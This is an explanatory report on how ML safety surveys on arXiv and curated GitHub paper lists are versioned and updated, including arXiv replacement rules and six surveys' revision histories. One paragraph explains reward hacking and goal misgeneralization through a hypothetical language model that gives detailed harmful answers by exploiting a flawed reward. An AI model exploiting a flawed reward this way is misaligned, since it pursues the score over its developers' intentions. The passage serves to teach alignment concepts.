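# Versioned arXiv surveys and curated GitHub paper lists in machine learning safety

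## What a versioned survey and a curated paper list are

A survey is a paper that reviews and organises other people's research instead of reporting new results. A paper list is a web page that sorts links to papers by topic, often adding only a date and the name of an institution. Both are common in machine learning safety, where researchers try to make capable AI systems behave as intended, understand how they work internally and protect them against misuse. People who publish surveys and lists also tend to promise that they will be kept up to date.

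Two websites make it easy to promise updates. arXiv, an online archive of research papers, lets authors post a new version of a paper under the same identifier. GitHub, a site for software projects, lets the owner of a page change it at any time. Neither site has editors who enforce an update schedule.

### What surveys do for their readers

A survey introduces newcomers to a field. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023) reviews research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In the forum post announcing the survey, the team offered it as a starting point for AI researchers new to the field and asked readers to point out missing references.

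Working researchers already know many of the papers in a survey, so they want something else from it. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) write in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* that a good survey typically proposes a taxonomy (a scheme of categories) for earlier work, criticises the best current methods, identifies open problems and cites both old and recent work accurately. For *Toward Living Narrative Reviews*, Fok, Siu and Weld (2025) interviewed 11 authors of computing surveys, and several of them said the real value lies in the open problems and future trends. One explained that people read surveys because they want to start their own research project.

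Policy readers, such as officials drafting rules for AI developers, seldom have time to read hundreds of technical papers. They may take a survey as the current state of knowledge, and they would have trouble noticing that it is out of date. Fok and colleagues warn that stale reviews can mislead decision-makers. They cite climate science, where US federal law requires an updated national summary every four years, the latest of which took more than 500 authors. Surveys on arXiv have no comparable requirement.

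### Why a survey goes out of date

A survey goes out of date as researchers publish new papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The conferences accepted 20,160 papers in 2025, and about 1,290 of these were on safety, more than half of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years.

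These figures show how fast a survey can age. One that covered every safety paper accepted up to the end of 2024 would cover about 41 percent of the total a year later. That figure is only a rough guide, because real surveys have narrower topics and many papers circulate months before a conference accepts them. It also depends on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro put work on robustness and on explaining narrow models in a separate class.

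Survey authors draw much of their material from arXiv, which has also grown. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, reports 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the number of new papers in October at about 42,000. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew much faster than those to arXiv as a whole, increasing more than sixfold over the same two years, as Avasthi (2026) notes in a post critical of arXiv's policies.

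Formal publication adds further delay. Most of the survey authors whom Fok and colleagues interviewed had done their research one to two years before official publication. An earlier analysis that Fok and colleagues cite suggests that some reviews are out of date the day they appear, and that over a quarter need an update within two years. But the pace varies by subject, and one interviewee in a slower field saw only a few relevant new papers a year.

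Surveys have also multiplied. Lin and colleagues found 10,063 computer science papers on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy" in the title, though a title search includes some papers that aren't surveys and misses some surveys. They also found more than five reviews of one technical standard, the Model Context Protocol, within about a month. A reader who finds several surveys of one topic needs to know which is current, and the year on the first page is a poor guide if the authors have revised the text since.

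### arXiv and its versions

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public without waiting for a journal or conference to accept it. Computer scientists usually post preprints on arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv has long been the main channel for circulating papers in physics, mathematics and computing before peer review. Volunteer moderators check whether a submission belongs on the site and has scholarly value, but arXiv does not referee papers.

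Every paper on arXiv has a permanent identifier. When authors post a revised version of a public paper, it keeps the same identifier but gets a higher version number (v1, then v2, and so on), and the earlier versions stay available. According to arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability*, a paper's page shows the most recent version unless the reader specifies another. The paper's page also includes a submission history, which lists every version with its date. Readers can use it to calculate the revision interval, the number of days between two successive versions.

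The survey by Ji and colleagues is a typical versioned survey. Its arXiv page includes the words "Continually updated", and the team has replaced the text several times since October 2023.

### GitHub and its paper lists

Programmers use GitHub to write software together, and its vocabulary comes from that work. GitHub describes a repository in its glossary as something like a project's folder, which holds the project's files and each file's revision history. The README is a text file about the project. GitHub displays it on the repository's front page, so it is usually the first thing a visitor sees. A commit is a recorded change to one or more files. Pushing sends commits to the copy on GitHub's servers, so the date of the last push shows when a change last reached the site.

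Outsiders can contribute to a repository in two main ways. They can open an issue, which is a discussion thread for a suggestion, task or question, or send a pull request, which contains a proposed change for the maintainers (the people who manage the repository) to accept or reject. Users can also star a repository to bookmark it or show appreciation. The number of stars shows how popular a repository is, but not whether anyone still maintains it.

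*The appropriation of GitHub for curation* (Wu et al., 2017) describes how programmers adapted GitHub, which was not designed for bibliographies, to hold lists of links. They filled the README, intended for a project's documentation, with links grouped under headings. In July 2014 the programmer Sindre Sorhus created a repository named "awesome", a list of such lists, and the word became a common prefix in their names. Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 curators, 11 of whom had used it in the name of their own repository.

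Safety researchers adopted the format and often the "Awesome" prefix. *Awesome LLM-Safety*, a list by the GitHub user ydyjya (2023), collects papers, talks and tutorials on the safety of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The README describes the list as "constantly updated" and recommends it to beginners as a guide and to experienced researchers as a way to fill gaps in their knowledge. On 31 January 2025, the repository had 1,137 stars and had last been updated a week earlier.

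### A survey, a list, or both

Some authors publish only a survey. *On the Essence and Prospect*, a survey of alignment methods in the proceedings of the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, sorts the methods into three families. Its abstract ends with the outlook for the field and offers no list or website. The paper's full title has "An Investigation" where most have "A Survey", so a title search like the one by Lin and colleagues could easily miss it. Authors who publish only a survey can update it under its existing identifier only by posting a replacement on arXiv. The copy in the proceedings doesn't change.

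Other authors publish a survey with a companion paper list or website that they mean to update between versions of the survey. Ji and colleagues, for example, have a website with tutorials, collections of papers and blog posts, which they promise in their abstract to update continually. A list is easier to update than a survey because adding a link changes only one line. Adding a paper to a survey can set off what Fok and colleagues call a cascade of revisions, since the authors may have to recalculate statistics, redraw figures and rewrite conclusions that depended on the old set of papers. But if only the website is updated, it can include new papers that the survey's argument doesn't take into account.

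A standalone list, such as *Awesome LLM-Safety*, does not belong to a survey. Its curator's judgement shows mainly in the choice of papers and the headings they are grouped under. Authors can open an issue to request that their paper be added, and people who have gathered a whole conference's worth of papers can send a pull request. The list is quick to scan, but it does not explain why two papers disagree or which has held up.

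Lin and colleagues propose "Dynamic Live Surveys", which would put the survey itself into a community repository with a full version history and combine automatic updates with human editing. This would remove the split between a slowly updated survey and a quickly updated list, but it would need people willing to do the editing.

### Three questions about a document that keeps changing

A promise to keep a survey or paper list current is weak evidence that it will be updated. Medicine has a longer tradition of "living" reviews, which their authors undertake to revise as new studies appear. Fok and colleagues report an analysis of living reviews on COVID-19 in which most had never received an update after first publication. Readers can similarly check how often surveys and paper lists in machine learning safety are updated, because arXiv keeps submission histories and GitHub records every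 commit.

Survey authors interviewed by Fok and colleagues thought updating their surveys was worthwhile for the community but saw little academic credit in it. List curators depend partly on strangers who send in papers, many of which they wrote themselves.

Ji and colleagues ask readers to cite their survey with the year 2023 and an arXiv identifier that has no version number. Someone who follows that citation gets the newest version, which may differ from the one the citing author read. Adding the version number to the end of the identifier, such as "v2", avoids this problem.

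How often a survey or list is updated depends on what counts as an update, and there are at least three ways to measure one. The simplest is the date of the latest version or push. Another is the amount changed, in words, sections or references. The third is coverage, which is the share of a sample of recent papers the document ought to include that it does include. If a list includes 30 of 50 sampled papers, its coverage is 60 percent.

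These measures can give very different results. A curator who fixes one broken link gives the repository a new date but changes nothing else. arXiv treats a translation of a paper as a new version, so a replacement can change every word without covering any new research. Coverage can rise while the amount changed stays small, as when a curator only adds forty links to a list. It can also fall while authors are working on an update, if new papers appear faster than the authors can read them.

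The amount of change is probably the hardest of the three to interpret. Fok and colleagues distinguish empirical updates, which add new evidence and examples, from structural updates, which alter the taxonomy or the order of sections, and interpretative updates, in which authors reconsider what the evidence means. A word count doesn't distinguish these types. One of their interviewees would not add a section for five new papers but would for 20 or 30, so a survey may absorb new work for a long time before its outline changes. Interpretative updates matter most to a reader who wants to know whether the authors still stand by their conclusions, but they may alter only a few sentences.

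Coverage comes closest to what most readers mean by "up to date", but the result depends on which papers are sampled and which parts of the repository are searched. In the January 2025 copy of *Awesome LLM-Safety*, the newest paper in the front-page tables dates from May 2024, eight months before the last push. The README explains that the front page keeps classic and influential papers while the fuller lists are in separate files, so the gap is not by itself a sign of neglect. The curator also lists a paper under every heading it fits, so a count of entries would overstate the number of papers. A fair test of coverage has to search the whole repository, count each paper once, and draw its sample from the topics the curator set out to cover.

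## How arXiv handles new versions of a paper

A date in an arXiv submission history is the day the authors submitted a version of the paper, which could be a rewritten survey or the same text with a typo corrected. How much a reader can infer from the date depends on arXiv's rules for replacements, which are the same for surveys as for other papers.

### Posting a replacement

To update a public paper, an author selects the Replace icon beside it on their arXiv user page and submits a new text along with metadata such as the title, authors, abstract and comments. According to *Submission Version Availability*, a replacement contains the full text of the article, so someone who has added three paragraphs to a long survey has to upload the whole survey again.

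arXiv stamps the new version with the time at which the author clicks "Submit article". Readers see it later. On the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, arXiv makes papers public at 20:00 US Eastern Time from Sunday to Thursday, and the deadline on weekdays is 14:00. A replacement submitted at 15:00 on a Friday gets Friday's date but normally becomes public on Monday evening, and moderation can delay it further. This hardly matters for a survey that its authors revise twice a year, though it can distort a revision interval of only a few days.

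Authors can correct what they have just submitted until the next deadline without creating another version. According to its guide *To replace an article*, arXiv counts Friday 14:00 to Monday 14:00 as a single day for this purpose. Edits made after the deadline but before the announcement don't create another version either, but they delay the announcement.

When the replacement becomes public, it gets the next version number, and the paper's address without a version number now leads to it. Authors can't remove the old texts, because arXiv regards every version as part of the permanent scientific record. Withdrawing a paper also adds a version, whose page shows the author's reason and has no text to download. The earlier versions remain readable.

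A later version of a paper may be shorter than an earlier one, for example because the authors condensed it for different readers. If authors split a long paper into shorter ones, arXiv's practice is to replace the long paper with one of the short ones and give the others new identifiers. A reader who followed an old link to a survey split this way would find only one part of it.

Titles and author lists can change too. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical imaging paper that had a different title in each of its four versions. The first title was about multi-task learning and the last was about reducing a model's variance. Someone searching for the paper by its first title might not recognise it under its last.

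### Why small corrections create new versions

Authors can't correct a title, abstract or comment without creating a new version. arXiv requires this because the change would otherwise carry the previous version's date. Without this rule, an author in a dispute over who had an idea first could add a claim to an abstract today and appear to have made it a year ago.

Authors can add three fields at any time without changing the version number or date: the journal reference, the DOI (digital object identifier) of a version published elsewhere, and the report number assigned by an author's institution. The journal reference has to be complete. According to arXiv's help page *Add Journal Reference*, a note that a journal has accepted the paper belongs in the Comments field.

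To announce on arXiv that a journal has accepted their survey, authors have to create a new version, even if the text hasn't changed. Once the journal publishes the survey, they can add the volume and page numbers without creating another version. A version with a recent date may therefore contain old text.

### What the identifier and the DOI lead to

An arXiv identifier starts with two digits for the year and two for the month in which arXiv first announced the paper, followed by a full stop and a serial number. The identifier stays the same when the paper is revised, so a survey that arXiv first announced in February 2025 will always have an identifier beginning with 2502.

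A link to an arXiv paper opens the newest version unless the identifier has a suffix such as "v2". A reader who follows a link with a suffix can still see whether there is a newer version. arXiv recommends that citations include the version number, subject category and date, as printed in the margin of the PDF.

arXiv also gives every paper a DOI, a permanent code that publishers and databases use to identify a document. The DOI consists of a prefix that is the same for all arXiv papers and the paper's own identifier. There is one DOI per paper. It leads to the latest version, and a replacement does not create a new one. Instead, arXiv sends the new metadata to DataCite, the organisation with which it registers its DOIs, and DataCite's record then describes the new version. If the authors have changed the title, the DOI's record has only the new title.

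Under DataCite's own guidance, *Connecting different versions, formats and more with Related Identifiers*, the owner of a document instead registers a new DOI for a major content update and links the DOIs in the metadata. Each major edition of a survey would then have its own DOI and description, but citations of the survey would be spread over several records. arXiv's practice keeps the citations together and suits most papers well enough. Most preprints have only one version, according to *Understanding DOIs for preprints* (2025), a post by openRxiv, the organisation behind the biology server bioRxiv. But when a survey is revised every few months, its arXiv DOI can't identify which version someone read.

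Other websites and researchers often take arXiv's dates from its machine-readable feeds, but these dates can mislead anyone measuring how often authors update a paper. The feed described in *Open Archives Initiative (OAI)* covers only the newest version of each paper, although one of its formats includes the version history. Each record also has a last-modified date, which may not match the date of any new version because arXiv has sometimes changed records in bulk.

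A second interface, which programmers use for searches, had a related fault in November 2025. Rutar (2025) reported in *API Response has incorrect "updated" date*, a thread on arXiv's discussion group, that the interface gave a September date for a paper whose latest version was from January. An arXiv staff member replied that the date probably came from an edit to the journal reference, and staff announced a repair the next day. The submission history on a paper's own page is a more reliable record of version dates.

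### How readers learn of a revision

arXiv asks authors to give the reason for a replacement in the Comments field, a line of free text below the abstract. Its sample comments are brief, such as "typos corrected, references added". arXiv warns that readers who find no explanation will generally assume the worst. The new comment takes the place of the old one, so authors need to copy over anything they want to keep, such as the page count.

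A survey's readers would benefit from more detail than "References added", which could mean three papers or three hundred and doesn't show whether the taxonomy or a conclusion has changed. A comment with the date of the latest literature search and the names of the rewritten sections would help someone who knew the previous version decide whether to read the new one. arXiv doesn't ask for this, and it publishes replacements whose comments give no reason for the new version.

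Readers can also learn of revisions from arXiv's daily emails. *Subscribe to daily listing emails* explains how to subscribe to a whole archive or to a subject category within it. It describes no way to follow a single paper, so someone waiting for a new version of one survey has to check its category's listing every day.

arXiv leaves revisions after the fifth version out of its emails to avoid "unnecessary noise". It also asks authors to replace a paper no more than once a week, and after the fifth version it enforces this as a limit.

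The weekly limit would hardly affect a survey, since it allows 52 new versions a year, far more than most teams could write. The email rule matters more, because only a paper's first four replacements, v2 to v5, appear in the emails. A survey updated monthly uses these up in four months, one updated quarterly in a year, and one updated annually in four years. After three years of monthly updates, subscribers would have received notice of only four of a survey's 36 replacements.

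Correcting an author's name or adding a note about journal acceptance uses up as much of the allowance as adding a new chapter. Authors who want subscribers to hear about major revisions therefore have reason to save up small changes and to check each upload before the deadline. This favours occasional large editions over the continuous updating promised in many surveys. It also gives a team a practical reason to keep a companion paper list, where they can add a paper the day it appears.

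Lin, Yu and colleagues found that only about 1 percent of 141,961 computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 had more than five versions. They attribute this to the email rule. That may be part of the explanation, but most papers report finished work and don't need five revisions. The figure is several years old and covers all kinds of papers, so it is a poor guide to how survey authors behave today.

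It is hard to tell how much attention a survey loses when it no longer appears in the emails. People also find surveys through search engines, colleagues and the reference lists of other papers, and links without a version suffix take them to the newest version. The rule mainly affects people who have already read the survey and have no other reason to return to it.

### arXiv's policy on living reviews

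arXiv has a short passage on surveys of this kind. Under the heading "Living reviews, annual updates", *Submission Version Availability* describes works to which authors regularly add information to keep them current. arXiv accepts that a community may be interested in the updates as updates. Even so, they appear only as versions of the original submission, which may be several years old.

Under this policy, a reader who follows a three-year-old citation without a version suffix arrives at the current survey and can still open the older versions to see what has changed. Authors benefit too, because citations of every version lead to the same record and can be counted together. If each annual update were a separate paper, citations would be divided among them, and some readers would keep using an old edition without knowing that a newer one existed.

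The main drawback is that a revised survey looks old. If a team posted a survey in 2023 and completely rewrote it in 2026, its identifier would still begin with 23. A reader scanning a reference list could reasonably take it for a 2023 survey and choose a newer one that covers less recent work. arXiv would not list the rewritten text among its new papers, and would also leave it out of the emails if it were the sixth version or later.

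Authors can't count on being able to submit a new edition as a separate paper. If a submission appears to be a revision of a recent one, arXiv may ask for it to become a version of the earlier paper. Since October 2026, replacing the old text has had the advantage of not counting toward the cap Boboris announced for new papers. Replacements have only their own weekly limit.

arXiv numbers all new versions with whole numbers, so the step from v3 to v4 could be a minor correction or a major expansion. Journals designed for living reviews can distinguish between kinds of update. The *Update Guidelines* from Living Reviews, a publisher of such journals, describe three, including the "fast-track" revision, a short annual update with minor changes and small additions for years in which little has happened in the field. A reader who knows the kind of revision knows roughly how much is new.

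The Living Reviews guidelines also tell authors that regular updates will bring their article more citations. Living Reviews has an interest in persuading authors to update, and the claim may not hold for arXiv, where updates get much less notice. But arXiv keeps all versions under a single record, so any extra citations at least go to the same survey. That is probably not enough reward, since the survey authors interviewed by Fok and colleagues expected little academic credit for updating.

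### Reading a survey's arXiv page

*Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on large AI models and defences against them, shows how these rules work in practice. On 28 July 2026, its arXiv page listed a submission date of 2 February 2025 and a sixth and latest version dated 14 April 2026.

The submission date is the date of v1, and it matches the identifier, which begins with 2502. Neither shows how recent the newest research in the survey is. The revision date shows that someone was still attending to the paper 14 months after its first submission, but not whether they added newer research, because changing only the comment would have produced the same date.

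The submission history lists a file size for each version, which is a rough sign of how much changed. The size fell from 3,343 KB in v3 to 1,431 KB in v4. Authors seldom cut half of a survey in one revision, and saving figures in a smaller format could explain the whole drop. The sizes of v5 and v6 are more informative. Both are 1,386 KB, although the authors submitted them more than eight months apart. Dozens of added papers would normally make a file at least a few kilobytes larger, so v6 probably differs little from v5. The matching sizes don't prove this, since arXiv rounds them and the authors could have cut about as much as they added.

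The comments list 706 papers, 60 pages, 3 figures and 14 tables, and link to a GitHub repository, but they include no reason for the revision. A reader can still open the page for v5 and check whether its comments list fewer papers. To find out what changed in the text, the reader would have to download both versions and compare them. arXiv also left v6 out of its daily emails, because its rule excludes versions after the fifth.

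The page has no journal reference, but this is weak evidence that the survey is unpublished. Lin, Yu and colleagues found that only 28.7 percent of the preprints in their sample were identified as published in arXiv's own records. When they also searched other databases and matched papers whose titles had changed, they found that about 77 percent had been peer reviewed and published. Some authors had revised their papers for publication and never posted the revisions on arXiv. The newest arXiv version may therefore be older than the journal version, and a reader who needs the latest text would need to check both.

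## How often safety surveys are revised and what the revisions change

Most papers on arXiv never get a second version. In *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions*, Klein and colleagues (2018) reported that about 35 percent of the 1.2 million papers then on the site had more than one version. The first edition of their study (2016) gave the same percentage when arXiv had 1.1 million papers. Both figures cover all subjects and kinds of paper.

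Papers that reach a journal tend to have more versions. Klein and colleagues matched preprints with journal articles available through the subscriptions of the University of California, Los Angeles. Of the matched preprints, 39 percent had two versions and 13 percent had three. In total, 58 percent had more than one, which leaves about 6 percent with four or more. Lin, Yu and colleagues likewise found that adequate revision was one feature that distinguished published computer science preprints from unpublished ones. Revision may improve a paper's chance of acceptance, but publication may also lead to more versions, since referees ask for changes and many authors then upload the accepted text.

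*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, gives a more recent figure. In its sample of 1,985 language-processing papers posted on arXiv in 2026, 819 (41 percent) had two or more versions. The final share will probably be higher, because the study appeared in October, when even the oldest papers had been online for less than ten months. The sample also leans towards papers for the field's main conferences, and new versions of these often contain the final text for the proceedings. The figure therefore can't show that researchers revise more than they did in 2018.

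The same study gives a rough idea of how many replacements change the text. It compares how often 793 papers used the phrase "rather than" in their first and latest versions. The rate differed in 679 of them. Barring errors in extracting the words, a different rate means the text changed, so at least 86 percent of these papers had probably changed in the body. The papers had also grown longer on average.

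Revisions to ordinary research papers are usually small. Klein and colleagues compared the earliest arXiv version of each paper with the published article, using five measures of textual similarity, and judged the differences insignificant. A survey that promises to include new research should change more.

### Six submission histories

The table below gives the revision histories of six surveys. The sample is hand-picked and favours surveys that have been revised often, so readers can use it to see how revision proceeds but not to estimate what share of safety surveys get revised.

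Four of the six surveys cover broad areas of safety or alignment. They are *AI Alignment*, *Safety at Scale*, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), and *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), which follows a language model from its training data to its use. The fifth is a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. The sixth, *A Survey of Large Language Models* by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), covers language models in general and is in the table because it has been revised unusually often.

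| Survey | First version | Latest version listed | Days between versions | Age of that version on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | March 2023 | v16, March 2025 | about two years in all | about 21 months |
| *AI Alignment* | 30 October 2023 | v6, 4 April 2025 | 2, 62, 55, 65, 338 | 20 months |
| Bereska and Gavves | April 2024 | v3, August 2024 | about four months in all | about 27 months |
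| Ma and colleagues | 2 February 2025 | v6, 14 April 2026 | 10, 35, 75, 61, 255 | 8 months |
| Wang and colleagues | 22 April 2025 | v4, 9 June 2025 | 48 in all | 18 months |
| *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* | 30 June 2026 | v1, 30 June 2026 | none | 5 months |

The last column gives the age of the version listed. If the authors have posted a newer version, the survey is more recent than the column shows.

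Three of these surveys have more than five versions. Only about 1 percent of the older computer science preprints studied by Lin, Yu and colleagues had that many. Even these three surveys were revised less often over time.

The two complete histories with six versions have very similar timing. *AI Alignment* reached v4 after 119 days and *Safety at Scale* after 120. The median interval between versions is 62 days for the first and 61 for the second. In both cases, more than half of the time between v1 and v6 fell between v5 and v6.

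Zhao and colleagues also began to post revisions less often. The title page of one version reads "v13 (major update on November 23, 2023)", so they had posted 13 versions in about eight months. They posted three more over the next 16 months. Wang and colleagues posted all four of their listed versions within seven weeks.

An average interval would hide this pattern. The six versions of *AI Alignment* appeared over 522 days, an average of 104 days apart, but on 5 December 2026 v6 was already 610 days old. The number of versions also does not show how recently a survey was revised. The survey by Zhao and colleagues has ten more versions than *Safety at Scale*, but its latest one is about a year older.

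Whether a single version suggests neglect also depends on the survey's age. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* appeared in mid-2026, so having only a v1 is weak evidence of neglect. It would be much stronger evidence for a survey from 2023.

### Revisions in the first weeks

A survey revised within days of its release has little new research to add, so the revision is more likely to fix problems in the first version. Authors notice errors once the paper is public, or hear from researchers whose work they left out.

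The second version of *AI Alignment* appeared two days after the first. The survey divides its subject into forward alignment (training systems to be aligned) and backward alignment (checking and governing them). In the abstract of v1, the team split forward alignment into learning from feedback, which it also called outer alignment, and overcoming distribution shift (when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training), which it also called inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system the right objective, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue it. The team dropped these second names from the abstract of v2. The comment on v2 gives the length (55 pages) and the number of references (802) but no reason for the change.

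The edit was small, but it concerns a real difficulty: the same behaviour can sometimes be classed as a failure of either outer or inner alignment. A later version of the survey gives the example of a language model that is trained to be harmless, honest and helpful but occasionally gives detailed harmful answers. If those answers would score badly under the reward used in training, the model has failed to carry the intended goal over to new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization and usually treat it as a failure of inner alignment. But the people who rated the answers may have had an incentive to favour helpful ones, and so given detailed harmful answers high scores. The model would then be exploiting a flawed reward, which is known as reward hacking and usually treated as a failure of outer alignment.

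It is unknown whether this difficulty prompted the edit. The correction, made after two days, changed how the authors related their own categories to established terms. Although the change was small by word count, in the terms Fok and colleagues use it is closer to an interpretative update than to the correction of a typo.

Early revisions to *Safety at Scale* are harder to judge because the evidence is mostly file sizes. The file grew by 168 KB, about 5 percent, in the ten days between v1 and v2, which could be several pages of text or one new figure. The next version came 35 days later and is the same size as v2, 3,343 KB. The file never grew after v2, although smaller figures could have offset added text.

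### New research in an old outline

*AI Alignment* shows most clearly what later revisions add, but dating its text takes some care. One copy is labeled "v4 (updated on Feb 27, 2024)" on its front page but cites a report by Anwar and colleagues on unsolved problems in the safety of language models, which first appeared in April 2024. The copy must therefore be v5 or v6, and the team apparently revised the text without changing the label. The stamp that arXiv prints in the margin is more reliable than a version number typed by the authors.

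The later text adds a section of about a page on weak-to-strong generalization, the question of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model to outperform the supervisor. OpenAI researchers introduced the term in December 2023, after v1 and v2. Another new section, a little longer, considers alignment from a "socio-technical" perspective, which covers the effects of AI systems on society as well as the systems themselves.

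Some additions are single sentences. The introduction describes the first global AI Safety Summit in the past tense and mentions the resulting declaration. The summit ended on 2 November 2023, the day after v2, so this passage can't have appeared in its present form before v3.

The outline has changed much less. When the team announced the survey in November 2023, it divided alignment research into learning from feedback, learning under distribution shift, assurance and governance, and the later text has the same four chapters. The team put weak-to-strong generalization in the chapter on feedback and the socio-technical section in the one on governance. Readers who know v1 would find the later version easy to navigate, but new work has to fit categories that predate it.

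The reference count barely changed either. A later arXiv comment on *AI Alignment*, written before v6, mentions the two new topics and gives 58 pages and 801 references, three more pages and one fewer reference than v2. The new sections account for most of the extra pages. The team may have removed about as many references as it added, or the reference count may be inexact, since authors type these comments by hand, though it differs from v2's and so wasn't left over from that version.

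A stable count makes sense because new papers take up space. *AI Alignment* has about 14 references per page, and *Safety at Scale* covers about 12 papers per page. At those densities, a hundred more papers would take seven or eight pages. Covering all the 2025 conference papers on safety that Silva and Oduro counted would take more than 90 pages, which is longer than either survey. To keep a survey readable, authors have to choose which papers to include and, after a few years, remove some.

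The new references are unevenly spread, so the same version can be fairly current in one chapter and half a year or more behind in another. In the later text, the opening discussion of misalignment risks cites more than 30 works, at most one of them from 2024. Near the end, the passages on learning human intentions and on detecting deceptive systems cite only five works in total, but three are from 2024. A sentence on open models still names Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna as the best known, although Meta had released Llama 3 in April 2024, shortly before v5.

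The share of references from the latest year can overstate or understate how much a survey changed between an early version and a late one. The later text of *AI Alignment* dates a paper by Ngo and colleagues to 2024, the year of its conference publication, although the paper had been on arXiv since 2022. Updating such dates makes a survey look newer even if it covers the same research. The new socio-technical section cites seven works, none dated 2024, so adding it does not raise the share. A fair comparison would use the date each cited paper first became public and would treat new references separately from old ones.

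### A new version with the same file size

The v6 file of *Safety at Scale* is the same size as v5, so it probably adds little new research, even though Ma and colleagues posted it 255 days later. They may have posted it because the survey was also published in *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security*, a journal for long reviews (volume 8, issue 3-4). Authors often post a last version to make the arXiv text or title match the published one. The title on the publisher's page matches that of v6, which suggests this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because v5 may have had the same title.

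Until someone compares the texts of v5 and v6, the safest assumption is that the survey's coverage ends around August 2025, the date of v5. Its newest research would then be about 16 months old on 5 December 2026, twice the age of v6. arXiv offers the survey's TeX source, the plain-text file used to produce the PDF, so a standard comparison program can mark every sentence that differs between the two versions. Comparing only the reference lists would take a few minutes and show whether v6 cites any papers from late 2025 or 2026.

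Zhao and colleagues reduced the need for this kind of investigation by putting the date of the last major update on the title page. A reader who opens v13 can see that they considered November 2023 the date of the last substantial change. The date takes up only one line, but someone has to remember to update it, as the outdated label in *AI Alignment* shows, and a wrong date is worse for readers than no date.

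### The journal text

Klein and colleagues found that preprints were close to the published articles, so for most papers it matters little which version people read. The choice can matter more for surveys, whose journal version may not be the final or best one, although readers often assume it is.

*ACM Computing Surveys* accepted *AI Alignment* in September 2025. Crossref, which registers DOIs for most scholarly publishers, records 225 references for the journal version, while the arXiv comment gives 801. Publishers supply the Crossref figure, and it may leave out references in online appendices, but the difference is too large to be a counting error. The journal version appears to be condensed, with a little over a quarter of the references.

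Readers looking for papers on a narrow topic will therefore find more of them in the arXiv version, even though it is older. The journal version is better for readers who need claims that referees have checked, because much of what the arXiv text cites is missing from the accepted article. The journal version's later publication date does not show which version has the newer research.

Journal publication also makes it less clear which text is a survey's "latest version", because the journal article isn't simply the next in arXiv's numbered series. If the authors uploaded the condensed article as v7, arXiv readers would by default get a survey with far fewer references than v6. Leaving v6 in place preserves the fuller text, but any improvements made for the referees after April 2025 may then exist only in the journal.

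The review by Bereska and Gavves went through three arXiv versions in four months of 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it the same year. Four months leaves little time to take in new research, so the revisions probably had more to do with preparing the article for publication than with keeping it current. The abstract contains no promise of updates. By December 2026 the latest version was more than two years old, and it is best read as an account of mechanistic interpretability in mid-2024.

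### Who revises, and when they stop

Safety surveys often have long author lists, but a revision depends on far fewer people. *Safety at Scale* has 48 authors, and its arXiv page lists one of them, Xingjun Ma, as the submitter. Other authors may write new passages, but someone has to collect them, make the numbering and references consistent, and upload the result. The many specialists help with revisions only if that person keeps asking them for material.

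*AI Alignment* lists 24 authors, including four joint lead authors, all at Peking University. In machine learning, lead authors are often students or junior researchers, who have the time to read hundreds of papers and the most to gain from a widely read survey. They are also the most likely to graduate or change subject within a few years. The team sensibly gave readers a shared email address instead of one author's personal address, so corrections can still arrive after a lead author has left.

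Reader feedback can reduce the work of finding new papers. When Ji and colleagues asked for missing references in their forum post, at least one reply only praised the passages on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The number of references readers supplied is unknown, but the total did not rise between v2 and the later comment. If the team added any suggested papers, it must have removed others, unless its count is wrong. Survey authors still have to read each suggested paper and decide whether it changes anything they wrote, which is harder than finding it.

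*AI Alignment* describes itself in its conclusion as a long-term project and warns that material in the field can become outdated after only a few years. Its GitHub repository was updated even less than the text. According to a May 2025 copy of the repository's record, the last push was on 2 November 2023, one day after the repository was created.

Other projects are a likely reason for the long gap before v6. Between May 2024 and April 2025, members of the team released a dataset for safety training, a framework for aligning models that handle several kinds of data, and a reasoning model. Each could lead to new papers, while another revision of the survey would not have been a new publication and would probably have earned little academic credit.

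Journal acceptance removes another reason to revise, which is that a better text may persuade a referee. Once the journal version is fixed, an update mainly benefits readers. *AI Alignment* fits this account, since its last listed version, v6, came five months before acceptance. That version may have been a response to referees, which would explain why the team returned to the text after 338 days, but the dates alone can't establish this. *Safety at Scale* doesn't show whether acceptance discourages revision, because it is unclear whether its v6 came before or after publication.

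The survey by Zhao and colleagues suggests that revision can slow down for more ordinary reasons. Their early versions appeared about every three weeks on average. Few teams could keep that up for years, and the text they had to maintain grew with each version. arXiv's email rule did not encourage them to continue, since subscribers would have been notified of only the first four of their 15 replacements.

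Authors can also continue the work in a new paper. In September 2025, the month *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted *AI Alignment*, members of the same team announced a survey of deception by AI systems. *AI Alignment* treats deception as one topic among many, so a separate paper could cover it in much more depth. A separate paper also appears among arXiv's new submissions, while a v7 of the older survey would not. The older survey's version number doesn't show whether its authors have written something newer on part of the subject, so it is worth searching for their names as well as checking for a later version.

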